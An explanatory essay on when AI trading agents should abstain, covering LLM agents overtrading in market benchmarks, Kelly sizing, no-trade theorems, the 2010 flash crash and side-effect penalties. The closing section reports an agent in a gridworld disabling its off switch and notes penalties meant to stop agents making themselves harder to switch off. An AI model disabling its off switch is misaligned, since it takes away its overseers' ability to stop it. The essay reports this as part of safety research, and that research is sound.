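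Even a well-timed defensive move is weak evidence of good judgement. On 10 October 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 found news of planned US tariffs on Chinese goods. It cut technology shares from about 99% of its US portfolio to 70% and held 17.3% in cash, so it avoided part of that day's fall of more than 3% in the Nasdaq index. Later that month, after reading a report that predicted slow growth in Chinese shares, it moved its Chinese portfolio into banks and energy companies and missed a rally. Fan and colleagues praise the US move and fault the Chinese one for relying on a single unverified report. But the model behaved in much the same way both times, and an owner who saw only the US move would have overestimated its judgement.

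### Why trade without an edge?

Four explanations come up repeatedly: the model is prompted to make a profit, it has to make decisions too often, it is overconfident, or fees make an otherwise harmless habit unprofitable. Only overconfidence has been tested in its own experiment, which measured market prices rather than whether agents declined trades.

In most of these tests, the agent is told to make a profit. The prompt in AI-Trader, for example, gives the long-term goal as maximising returns. Wang's prompt does not mention profit. It describes the task as managing a portfolio and explains that an empty list of orders leaves everything unchanged. The agents still made an average of 100 trades per run. Agents can therefore trade without an edge even when they are not explicitly told to make a profit, although a model may well infer that a portfolio manager should try to make money. Nobody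 has yet compared the same agent with and without the instruction.

It is not sufficient either. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built a simulated market in which 20 copies of one model traded a single stock for 20 rounds. They instructed every agent to maximise its wealth and told it that the stock was always worth exactly 14 units. Copies of DeepSeek-V3 traded almost exactly at 14, while copies of GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B typically produced prices about 10 units away from it. Paying more than 14 can make sense for an agent that expects to resell at a higher price, and during bubbles many agents wrote that this was their plan. But different models behaved very differently under the same instruction.

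In Prediction Arena, the number of trades probably depends a good deal on how often the models are prompted for a decision. Each model made a decision every half-hour, which gave it about 2,700 chances to trade over the 57 days. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which made 886 trades, must have declined most of them. An agent that wrongly saw a profitable trade in only one of every 20 decisions would still make more than 130 trades, about as many as Grok 4.1 Fast made. However, Wang's agents decided only once a week and made about two trades each time, so frequent prompting cannot be the whole explanation. None of these experiments varied the time between decisions while keeping the market the same.

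Overconfidence is consistent with the losses on Kalshi, where the prompt required a model to expect a profit before each trade. The more direct evidence is mixed. Wang compared runs that showed real company names and dates with runs that hid them. With the real names, the agents took more market risk in 38 of 43 pairs but chose stocks no better. They also did not consistently invest less when Wang removed all the headlines. GPT-5.6 Luna put 13.9 percentage points more of its money into stocks, while Gemini 3.5 Flash put in 6.4 points less. The headlines had no value for these agents, so trading without them did no harm. But when Wang let three models borrow enough to double their positions, none of them did, which is evidence against overconfidence.

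Ouyang and Sui changed the agents' prompts to strengthen or weaken one tendency at a time. Encouraging agents to follow price trends raised the market price from about 17 to 22, and encouraging them to buy into a bubble and sell later had almost the same effect. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged overconfidence made no significant difference. Overconfidence could still be a cause, because a prompt may fail to change how confident a model is, and two overconfident agents who disagree can trade heavily without moving the price. A better test would record the model's estimated probability before each trade and compare it with the outcome. Zhang and colleagues propose a related analysis that compares the models' estimates with market prices rather than outcomes.

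Trading costs explain part of the losses but not the decision to trade, since an agent that understood its costs and knew it had no edge would not have traded. On Kalshi, the spread was often 2 to 5 cents. For a $100 purchase of 200 contracts at 50 cents each, half of the spread costs $2 to $5. GPT-5.2 lost an average of $4.54 per trade, so if its trades were about that size, costs alone could account for most of its loss. Grok 4.1 Fast lost $24 per trade, which costs could account for only if its trades were several times larger. Bad forecasts are the more likely cause, since so few of its positions won.

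Wang's experiments show that a prompt can change how much an agent puts at risk. An instruction to keep at least 30% in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or risky cut the share of its account that GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs. The instruction also reduced the largest fall in the account's value by 9.4 points, but it did not measurably improve returns or the choice of stocks. The agent could follow this rule without knowing which of its trades had an edge.

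## When does decision theory say not to trade?

The agents on Kalshi were told to trade only when they expected a profit, but this did little to restrain them because they relied on their own inaccurate estimates. Decision theory offers stricter rules. Some reduce the size of a trade when the forecast is doubtful, and others allow a trade only if it looks good under every forecast the agent has reason to take seriously. All of these rules require some measure of how wrong the forecast might be, but they don't provide a way to get one.

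### An agent that trusts its forecast

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and an agent with $10,000 believes the chance is 66%. Each contract then has an expected profit of 6 cents before costs. An agent that maximised expected profit would spend all $10,000, and would lose it all about one time in three even if its forecast was right. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, pointed out that a gambler who keeps betting everything is certain to go broke eventually. He proposed maximising the expected logarithm of capital instead, which gives the fastest long-run growth for a gambler who can reinvest.

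Let p be the believed probability, q the price and f the fraction of capital spent. The agent ends up with 1 + f(1 − q)/q times its capital if the event happens and 1 − f times its capital if it doesn't, so the expected logarithm of its growth is

p log(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest at f = (p − q)/(1 − q). *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) uses this form of Kelly's rule for contracts of this kind. Here the formula gives 0.06/0.40, or 15% of capital, so the agent spends $1,500 and either gains $1,000 or loses the $1,500. If p were below q, the agent would buy the opposite side.

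The result depends heavily on p. The table shows the expected growth per bet when the agent believes the chance is 66% but the true chance may be lower. Quarter Kelly means spending a quarter of the amount the formula gives, or 3.75% of capital ($375).

| True chance | Full Kelly ($1,500) | Quarter Kelly ($375) |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | +0.76% | +0.33% |
| 63% | −0.01% | +0.14% |
| 60% | −0.78% | −0.05% |

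A forecast error of three percentage points removes all the growth from full Kelly, and an error of six makes the account shrink about as fast as the agent expected it to grow. Quarter Kelly gives up more than half the growth if the forecast is right but loses very little if it is wrong. According to *KellyBench* (2026), the professional gambler Bill Benter bet a fraction of the Kelly amount for this reason, and capped his bets because large ones moved the odds against him.

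*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives the best fraction of the Kelly bet as s²/(s² + τ²), where s² is the variance of the real edges and τ² is the variance of the errors in estimating them. If the two are equal, half Kelly is best and full Kelly has no expected growth. Quarter Kelly is best when the error variance is three times the edge variance. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) has a formula for a similar case, an even-money bet with a fixed edge. When the typical error is as large as the edge, full Kelly gets about 24% of the growth that perfect knowledge would give, and halving every bet raises this to about 60%. When the typical error is a quarter of the edge, full Kelly gets 94% and smaller bets barely help, which may be why the paper reports difficulty in improving on full Kelly.

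Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting a fraction of the Kelly amount is the same as betting the full amount on a belief closer to the market price. An agent that uses quarter Kelly behaves as if it gave its own forecast a weight of one quarter and the market price a weight of three quarters. In the example, its belief becomes 61.5%, and the full Kelly bet on that belief is again 3.75% of capital. This weighting makes sense if the market price reflects about three times as much relevant evidence as the agent has.

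*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) proves that betting nothing is optimal only if no available bet has a positive expected profit. If any bet does, the Kelly rule bets something, so an agent that bets a quarter of the Kelly amount still trades.

Smaller bets may also be the wrong remedy for a forecaster whose largest perceived edges are mistakes. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) replayed a Polymarket agent's archived forecasts under different trading rules. Spending $10 on each of the 58 forecasts that showed an edge lost 10.7% of the money staked. Spending the same total in proportion to the perceived edge lost 55.5%, so the forecasts that disagreed most with the market did worst. Filters that rejected trades for old data, low confidence, thin markets or too much money on one event left 42 trades, which lost 4.7% at $10 each and gained 15.9% with quarter Kelly. A few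 lucky trades could account for that gain, which was only $131. Quarter Kelly also bets more on larger perceived edges, so it isn't obvious why it helped when betting in proportion to the edge had lost so much.

### Costs and the order of the arithmetic

If trading costs 2 cents per contract, buying at 60 cents makes sense only if the agent's forecast is above 62%, and buying the opposite side only if it is below 58%. For any forecast in between, the agent should not trade. Kelly derived a similar result for racetracks, which keep a share of all the money bet. If no horse's chance of winning is high enough to cover the track's share, the gambler places no bets.

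This no-trade region offers little protection to an agent that forecasts badly, because its width depends on trading costs and not on what the agent knows. The protection improves if the agent moves its forecast towards the market price before subtracting costs. For example, an agent might forecast 66% when the market's probability is 60% and a contract costs 62 cents including trading costs. If the agent subtracts costs first, it has an edge of 4 cents and a Kelly fraction of 10.5%, and it spends a quarter of that fraction, about $263. If it first moves its forecast three quarters of the way to the market's, it gets 61.5%, which is too low to justify paying 62 cents, so it does not trade. The two methods give identical bets when trading is free, but when trading has a cost, the second abstains from some trades that the first would make.

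### A range of probabilities

Suppose instead that the agent has three forecasting models, with estimates of 55%, 66% and 72%, and no good reason to prefer one of them. Averaging the estimates would hide how much they differ.

Dow and Werlang's *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio* (1988, published 1992) studies an investor who dislikes this kind of uncertainty. In the standard theory, an investor with no position stays out of an asset at exactly one price, its expected value. At any lower price, a small enough purchase is worth making, because as a position gets smaller, its risk shrinks faster than its expected gain. Dow and Werlang's investor judges each position by its worst expected value across a set of probabilities, and stays out over a range of prices. The range widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty.

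In Dow and Werlang's model, the weights an investor puts on an event and its opposite can add up to less than one. *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2009) gives the example of an asset that will be worth either 1 or 3. The investor gives the low value a weight of 0.3 and the high value 0.4, which leaves 0.3 unassigned. When considering a purchase, the investor adds the missing 0.3 to the low value's weight, so the asset is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. When considering a short sale, which profits if the value is low, the investor adds it to the high value's weight and gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4. At prices between 1.8 and 2.4, the investor neither buys nor sells. Chateauneuf and Ventura prove that such a range exists whenever the investor is not risk-seeking and the weights on an event and its opposite never add up to more than one.

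If the agent's probability estimates range from 55% to 72%, it buys the contract only below 55 cents and sells it only above 72. At 60 cents, buying would lose 5 cents on average if the true chance were 55%, and selling would lose 12 cents if it were 72%. A trading cost of 2 cents widens the range, so the agent does nothing between 53 and 74 cents. Not buying at 60 cents is abstention in the strict sense. The middle forecast of 66% still implies an average profit of 4 cents after costs, but the agent declines because it cannot rule out an average loss.

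The same set of probabilities can determine how much to trade. Sun and Boyd (2018), in *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*, choose the bet with the highest growth under the worst probability in the set. At a price of 50 cents plus costs, the Kelly fraction is 29% for an agent that trusts the 66% forecast and 6.25% for one that must allow for a probability as low as 55%.

Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, reached a similar rule by dropping the standard assumption that a person can always rank two options or call them equal. He added an assumption of inertia, under which a person keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, explain that "better" here means having a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Bewley's rule gives the same limits of 55 and 72 cents before costs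 for an agent with no position, but the two rules can give opposite answers for an agent that already holds contracts.

### Why is someone willing to sell?

So far we have taken the price as given, but the seller may know something the agent doesn't. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) shows how much an agent can infer from the seller's willingness to trade. In the paper's example, two traders consider an even-money bet of $1, which trader 1 wins if a certain event happens. One of five signals occurs, and each trader gets only partial information about which one.

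| Signal | How often it occurs | Chance of the event | Trader 1 learns | Trader 2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 occurs. Trader 1 knows that it is 3 or 4 and calculates a two-thirds chance of winning. Trader 2 knows that it is 2 or 3 and also calculates a two-thirds chance of winning. Both accept, although anyone who knew the exact signal would see an even bet.

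Now suppose each trader thinks about when the other would accept. Trader 2 would refuse after signal 1, because the event is then 80% likely. So if trader 1 learns "1 or 2" and trader 2 still accepts, the signal must be 2, and trader 1 will probably lose. Trader 1 should therefore refuse after learning "1 or 2", and would refuse after signal 5 anyway. Trader 2 can work this out too. If trader 2 learns "4 or 5" and trader 1 accepts, the signal must be 4, which is bad for trader 2. That leaves only signal 3, when the bet is worth nothing to either trader, and even a slightly risk-averse trader would decline it.

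Milgrom and Stokey's general theorem covers risk-averse traders who agree on how to interpret evidence and have already made every trade that benefits them for reasons other than new information, such as insurance. These traders will not trade on new private information if everyone's willingness to trade is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

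People do trade, so some of the conditions must fail. Some sellers need cash or want to reduce a risk, and others are simply wrong. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects to the theorem's assumption that every trader can work out the equilibrium price, because it leaves unexplained how information gets into prices. This is a good objection to the theorem as a description of markets, but it is much less useful to an agent that cannot say why its counterparty is selling. Few sellers of a contract on Tuesday's temperature in Miami are likely to be insuring themselves.

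A weaker version of the argument does not require perfect rationality. Suppose the agent's 66% estimate is an average of two equally likely cases, one in which the true chance is 80% and one in which it is 52%. The agent offers to buy at 60 cents. Half of the potential sellers know nothing and will always sell, while the other half know which case is true and sell only if it is 52%. A sale is then twice as likely in the bad case, so once someone accepts the offer, the chance of the event falls to 61.3%, very close to the 61.5% that quarter Kelly implies. The agent's edge shrinks from 6 cents to 1.3, less than the 2-cent cost.

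Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the no-trade theorems imply an agent should give its own forecast no weight when everyone is rational. They don't think this describes real markets, but they report that in one online prediction contest, the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. They suggest letting the agent's results set the weight. If the agent starts with half the weight on its own forecasts and half on the price, it can lose at most half its money before costs. Starting with 5% on its own forecasts limits the loss to 5%, but the agent would then learn slowly. If the true probability were always 66%, as the agent forecast, and the market price were always 60%, the agent would need roughly 385 settled, independent bets before its own forecasts carried as much weight as the price.

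### Who chooses the set?

Using a set of probabilities means that both the lowest and the highest are open to debate, instead of a single number. If the designer left out the model that forecast 55%, the set would run from 66% to 72%, and the agent would buy at 60 cents even after costs. Sun and Boyd describe several ways to build a set, including a list of rival forecasts, a percentage band around a central forecast and all distributions within a certain statistical distance. Their method works with any of these but cannot determine how large the set should be. An agent with a single probability depends just as much on its designer's choices, but those choices are harder to see. With a set, the owner can at least see which forecast would have to be wrong for the trade to be a bad one.

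If the agent can choose its own set, and training rewards profit during a period when trading happens to be profitable, training will favour narrow sets whether or not the forecasts justify them. How an agent can estimate its uncertainty from data is a separate problem, but the agent should at least not be able to shrink the estimate whenever a trade looks attractive.

A set that is too wide has the opposite problem, since an agent that treats every probability from 0 to 100% as possible will not trade at any price. More data may not fix this. The usual method, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, updates each member of the set separately. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses cases in which the set then stays as wide as before, however much evidence arrives. This happens if there is no limit on how strongly the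 starting beliefs in the set can resist evidence, because any amount of data will leave some of them almost unchanged.

The designer can avoid this by limiting how much weight a starting belief carries relative to the data. Suppose a type of contract has paid out 80 times in 100, and the agent allows starting beliefs worth at most 20 observations. Its set of probabilities for the next payout then runs from 67% to 83%. After 800 payouts in 1,000, the set runs from 78% to 80%. With no observations, it runs from 0 to 100% and the agent abstains, which seems right when a major exchange freezes withdrawals for the first time. But the method works only if the past cases resemble the present one. After a distribution shift, an agent that still counted its 1,000 old observations would have a narrow set around the wrong value.

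### What counts as doing nothing?

Before costs, an agent with a single probability ends up with the same holding whatever position it starts from. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) extends the Kelly formula to a trader who already holds contracts. In the first example, once the agent has bought its 2,500 contracts and has $8,500 in cash, the formula gives a further bet of zero. If the agent held more contracts, the result would be negative and it would sell some.

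Bewley's rule, by contrast, favors the agent's current position. Suppose an agent holds 1,000 contracts when disturbing news widens its set of probabilities to between 55% and 72%, and the price is 60 cents. Selling is worse than holding if the true chance is 72%, so the agent keeps its position under Bewley's rule. An agent with the same beliefs but no contracts would stay out at that price. Dow and Werlang's investor, who compares worst cases, would sell the 1,000 contracts, because each is worth 55 cents at worst if kept and brings in 58 cents after costs if sold.

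The status quo can also depend on details of the contract. If an agent does nothing, a future with an expiry date eventually expires, while a perpetual future stays open until someone closes it or the platform liquidates it. An agent that treats "send no order" as the status quo would therefore let one position lapse and keep a nearly identical one indefinitely. A market maker that sends no new orders can still acquire new positions when other traders fill its open quotes.

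Bewley's later version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is largely an attempt to make the inertia assumption precise and to show that it is rational. The owner of a trading agent can settle much of the question by defining the status quo in advance, for example as having no open orders and no leveraged position. The agent would then need a good reason to keep a leveraged position open, not to close it. That seems safer for an account that could be liquidated overnight, but it means paying to close positions that might have been fine to keep.

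### Does caution throw away profit?

A cautious agent can give up a certain profit. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes two bets on the same event, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not, while the second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. An agent that takes both gains $5 whatever happens. The first bet is favourable only if the event's probability is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%. An agent whose probabilities for the event range from 10% to 80% can therefore reject both bets and give up a sure gain it could see in advance. Elga concludes that a rational agent must assign each event a single probability.

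Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that an agent with a set of probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga's argument is inadequate. Elga later conceded part of the point in a correction. An agent that maximises its worst expected outcome and plans ahead can foresee that it will want the second bet if it takes the first, and that rejecting the first means rejecting both. Since $5 is better than nothing, it takes both.

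Trading agents can face the same problem. Suppose one side of a contract costs 59 cents including fees and the opposite side costs 39. Buying both costs 98 cents and always pays $1. An agent that believes the first side has a 55% to 72% chance of paying out, and that checks each order separately, will refuse both, since the first could lose 4 cents on average and the second 11. If it checks the pair as a single trade, it will find a profit of 2 cents under every probability, and even Bewley's rule allows the trade. Kelly noticed something similar in racetrack betting, where a gambler with one good bet may sensibly add others that lose money on average, because they pay off when the good one fails. So a safeguard that tests every order in isolation will block some sound trades. Testing the whole plan avoids this, but the agent may then buy one side and find that the other is no longer available.

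More commonly, caution gives up uncertain profits. Sun and Boyd simulated a 20-horse race in which each outcome's probability could differ from the central estimate by up to 26% of its value. If the central estimate was right, ordinary Kelly bets grew the bettor's money by 4.3% per race and cautious bets by about half that, 2.2%. Under the worst probabilities for each strategy, ordinary bets lost 2.2% per race and cautious bets gained 0.7%. Sun and Boyd chose this range of probabilities so that ordinary Kelly would lose money in the worst case, so the results illustrate the trade-off but don't show how often caution helps in a real market.

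Whether caution is worth the lost growth depends on how likely the agent is to have an edge. A horse-racing syndicate with years of profitable records would lose a lot by giving up half of its growth. A language model with a record like those on Kalshi probably wouldn't have earned most of the profit that caution appears to give up. This favours putting the burden of proof on the agent, although the evidence comes from a few short trials and a much better forecaster would change that conclusion.

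Caution doesn't always reduce the total amount an investor puts at risk. Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, found that with two risky assets, an investor who is averse to uncertainty may hold less of one but so much more of the other that their total risky holdings rise. An owner who wants an agent to risk less money overall therefore needs a separate limit on its total exposure.

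### Whose losses count?

All of these rules count only the money in the agent's own account. Bewley's rule allows a sale that liquidates other people's positions if the agent expects to profit under every probability distribution in its set. Benter's limits on the size of his bets kept him from worsening his own odds, and any benefit to other gamblers was incidental. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem covers only the people who agree to a trade, not others affected by the resulting price.

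The rules would also affect a market differently if many agents followed them. After alarming news, agents that used Bewley's rule would keep their positions and stop trading, while agents that compared worst cases would all try to sell at once. Either response could hurt other traders, who might find no buyers or see the price collapse, but the agents would not consider that harm. For example, a market maker that withdraws its quotes may have judged its own risk correctly and still leave other traders with nobody to trade with.

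## When does stopping do harm?

Stopping does little harm when an agent has no open orders and no position. If the agent holds a leveraged position, waiting can lose its owner money, and if it has quotes in the market, withdrawing them can hurt other traders. The harm is greatest when many agents stop at once, as many trading firms did in the US stock market on 6 May 2010.

### Waiting at five times leverage

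Suppose an agent buys five ether contracts at $2,000 each and backs this $10,000 position with $2,000 in its account. A major exchange then freezes withdrawals. The agent recognises that it can no longer judge the market, so it sends no orders while the price falls.

| Price of ether | Loss so far | Backing left | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 | 5 times |
| $1,900 | $500 | $1,500 | 6.3 times |
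| $1,800 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 9 times |
| $1,700 | $1,500 | $500 | 17 times |
| $1,600 | $2,000 | $0 | none left to measure |

Suppose an agent buys ether at $2,000 with five times leverage, so a 20% fall would use up its entire stake. If the agent then stops trading and the price falls to $1,700, its leverage more than triples. If the platform requires backing of at least 5% of the position's value, it liquidates the account at about $1,684.

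The danger depends on how long the agent waits. If hourly price changes are independent and typically about 1%, the typical change grows with the square root of time, reaching about 4% over 16 hours and 8% over 64. Waiting ten minutes for the owner to answer a message is therefore reasonable, but waiting through a weekend is much riskier. A market the agent cannot judge is also probably moving more than usual.

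Closing the whole position at once would cost $3.50 at the usual $1 spread, or $51 if the spread had widened to $20. The agent can't rely on any expected profit, so $51 seems a small cost for removing the risk of losing $2,000. But suppose buyers want only two contracts at $1,990 and the next-highest bid is $1,700. Closing all five contracts would then cost about $920. Selling only two would cost about $20 and leave three contracts backed by $1,980, so the price would have to fall by a third instead of a fifth to use up the backing.

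### Choosing a default

A designer has to decide in advance what the agent will do when it cannot judge the market. Each of the usual options fails under some conditions.

| Default | What the agent does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Sends nothing and leaves everything open | Leverage is high, or other traders can still accept its quotes |
| Cancel quotes | Withdraws its offers but keeps its position | The position is large, or other market makers cancel too |
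| Hedge | Opens a second position that should gain when the first loses | The two prices come apart, or the hedge moves the market |
| Unwind slowly | Closes the position in small pieces | The price falls faster than the agent sells |
| Close at once | Sends one order for the whole position | Few people will trade at a reasonable price |

Freezing, which Bewley's status quo rule would recommend, suits a position without leverage that the owner can afford to keep. Hedging is often riskier than it looks. The agent could sell five ether contracts on another exchange so that a gain there would offset a loss on the original position. But the platform holding the losing position counts only the money in the agent's account there, and it may liquidate the position before the gain can be transferred. The risk grows when exchanges halt withdrawals, because traders who cannot move coins between exchanges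 cannot close price gaps between them.

A hedge can also move the price against the agent. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025) trained an agent in simulation to act as a market maker in options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a set price. The trained agent's remaining penalty for hedging was 2.11 when it started 25 units short and 17.15 when it started 100 units short, about eight times as much for a position four times as large. The pattern was less regular for long positions. In one version of the market, the agent first hedged aggressively, then learned to control its position through its quotes. A market maker can do this by offering worse prices to traders who would add to its position and better prices to those who would reduce it. The agent also met a requirement to stay active, so at least in simulation, a market maker can reduce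 its risk without leaving the market.

Traders usually close large positions through many small orders. *$L_p$ regularized portfolio optimization* (2014) describes the usual finding that such a series of orders moves the price in proportion to the square root of its total size. Closing a position four times as large therefore moves the price twice as far and costs eight times as much. Splitting the order gives new buyers time to arrive, but the unsold part remains exposed to price changes.

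A small retail agent can reasonably cancel its open orders, sell enough to survive a long wait and then ask its owner, because its few contracts will hardly affect the price. A fund with billions of dollars to sell can't reasonably do the same, and in 2010 one such fund's hedge contributed to a crash.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reconstructed the flash crash in a joint staff report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of the report's summary.

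Worries about European government debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5%. Open offers to buy the E-Mini, a heavily traded future on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. The company had made an earlier sale of this size partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale had taken more than five hours.

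An algorithm that sets its selling rate only by trading volume can speed up when it should slow down. If it targets 9% of the previous minute's volume and other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, it tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume doubles, it tries to sell 1,800, even though no new buyers have appeared.

Something close to this happened. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them. They had accumulated about 3,300 by 2:41, and over the next few minutes they sold about 2,000 while trading nearly 140,000. As volume rose, the algorithm sold faster. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding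 shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the E-Mini reopened with buyers at 1,056.50 and climbed to 1,097 within three minutes, a gain of almost 4%. The fund's algorithm kept selling as prices rose, until about 2:51.

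This algorithm should have stopped, and even a crude rule to pause after a 2% fall would have stopped it before the last and steepest part of the decline. The fund would have remained exposed to the shares it already owned, as it had been at 2:31, and could have resumed selling later. Stopping would have harmed nobody else, because the algorithm was accepting other traders' offers to buy and had no offers of its own to withdraw.

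### The firms that did stop

A second collapse began in individual shares at about 2:45, just as the E-Mini started to recover. Many market makers had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) reports that firms later told regulators they had not known whether prices were really moving so fast or their data was faulty. They could not trade on faulty data, and they did not necessarily want to trade if the prices were real. MarketWatch adds that some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, which their strategies were not designed to handle.

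The firms were also unsure which trades the exchanges would later cancel. Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 shares at $20 during the collapse and sells them at $50 when the price recovers. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm owes 1,000 shares it doesn't have and could lose money on a trade it judged correctly.

Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others switched to manual trading but could follow only some of the stocks they traded because volume rose almost tenfold. Firms that normally filled retail customers' orders in-house sent most of those orders to the exchanges, where few buyers remained. Many were stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level.

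Customers who had asked to sell at the best available price sometimes received one cent per share, and some buyers paid $100,000 per share. These prices came from stub quotes, which market makers set far from any realistic price so that they could meet a duty to quote continuously without really trading. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The damage was severe but limited to a small part of the market, since over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

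Even large companies were affected. Berman notes that Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, when almost 500,000 shares changed hands. Buyers might have halted the fall at 23% with about $25 million. The price then rose by more than 25% in five minutes. The firms that held back missed a very profitable trade, but they could not have been confident of that beforehand.

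Each firm detected a situation outside its experience, suspected its own data and stopped, which is a fairly good example of abstention. Stopping still did harm because these firms supplied the offers that everyone else needed. Berman compares the scattered pauses to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting, so many people can't see. Unlike a private pause, the exchange's five-second pause also stopped the sellers. It probably helped the E-Mini, although prices might have been about to recover anyway. It did not protect the individual shares.

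### The dispute over causes

Traders and researchers disagree about how much the large sale mattered. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the official explanation did not convince everyone in the industry. One reason for doubt is that the algorithm sold about half of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, while the price was rising. Its individual sales also didn't match all of the price moves. Berman replies that the order worked indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over the following minutes. That is plausible, but harder to prove than a direct effect. The fund was also not the only large seller. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while investors of its general type sold more than 80,000 in total and bought only about 50,000.

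The role of high-frequency traders in the crash is also disputed. In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers chiefly blamed the crash on overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, which analysed the exchange's own trading records, found instead that high-frequency traders did not cause it and traded as they had on the previous three days, with high volume and small positions.

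High-frequency traders may still have made the fall worse. A group of firms that normally holds at most 4,000 contracts cannot absorb a sale of 75,000, and when it reaches its limit it has to sell too. Berman likewise rejects both the idea that high-frequency traders started the crash by flooding exchanges with orders and the idea that they stabilised prices. In the stock market, 17 such firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the money traded. They became net sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45 and traded much less afterwards.

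In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-Mini orders that he meant to cancel, to mislead other traders. The charges covered 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. It is still unclear how much his orders contributed to the crash.

The evidence about the second collapse is stronger, because it comes from the firms that withdrew. Firms have a reason to describe their withdrawal to a regulator as prudent, but the exchanges' data also show that the offers were missing.

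### Penalising side effects

AI safety researchers have studied the general problem of making an agent account for harm that its reward leaves out. A side effect is a disruption that an agent causes but its task doesn't require, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. Listing every possible side effect in advance is impractical, so researchers have tried to penalise them all with one formula.

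Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

reward − β × d(s, b)

Here s is the state that the agent's action produces, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how much worse s is than b, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For relative reachability, the measure is

d(s, b) = average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

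R(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, lower if x takes many steps to reach, and 0 if the agent can never reach x from s. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the agent receives a penalty, and the penalty is larger if it breaks a hundred vases.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to do other tasks:

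reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still collect on task i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose three extra tasks are worth 10, 8 and 2 after doing nothing, and 7, 8 and 3 after the action. The changes add up to 4, and dividing by 20, the tasks' total worth after doing nothing, gives a penalty of 0.2λ. The penalty counts increases as much as decreases, partly so that the agent does not gain by making itself harder to switch off.

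Both teams tested their methods in gridworlds, puzzles in which an agent moves around a small board. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated tasks could discourage side effects, although the simplest version of their agent still disabled its off switch in one puzzle.

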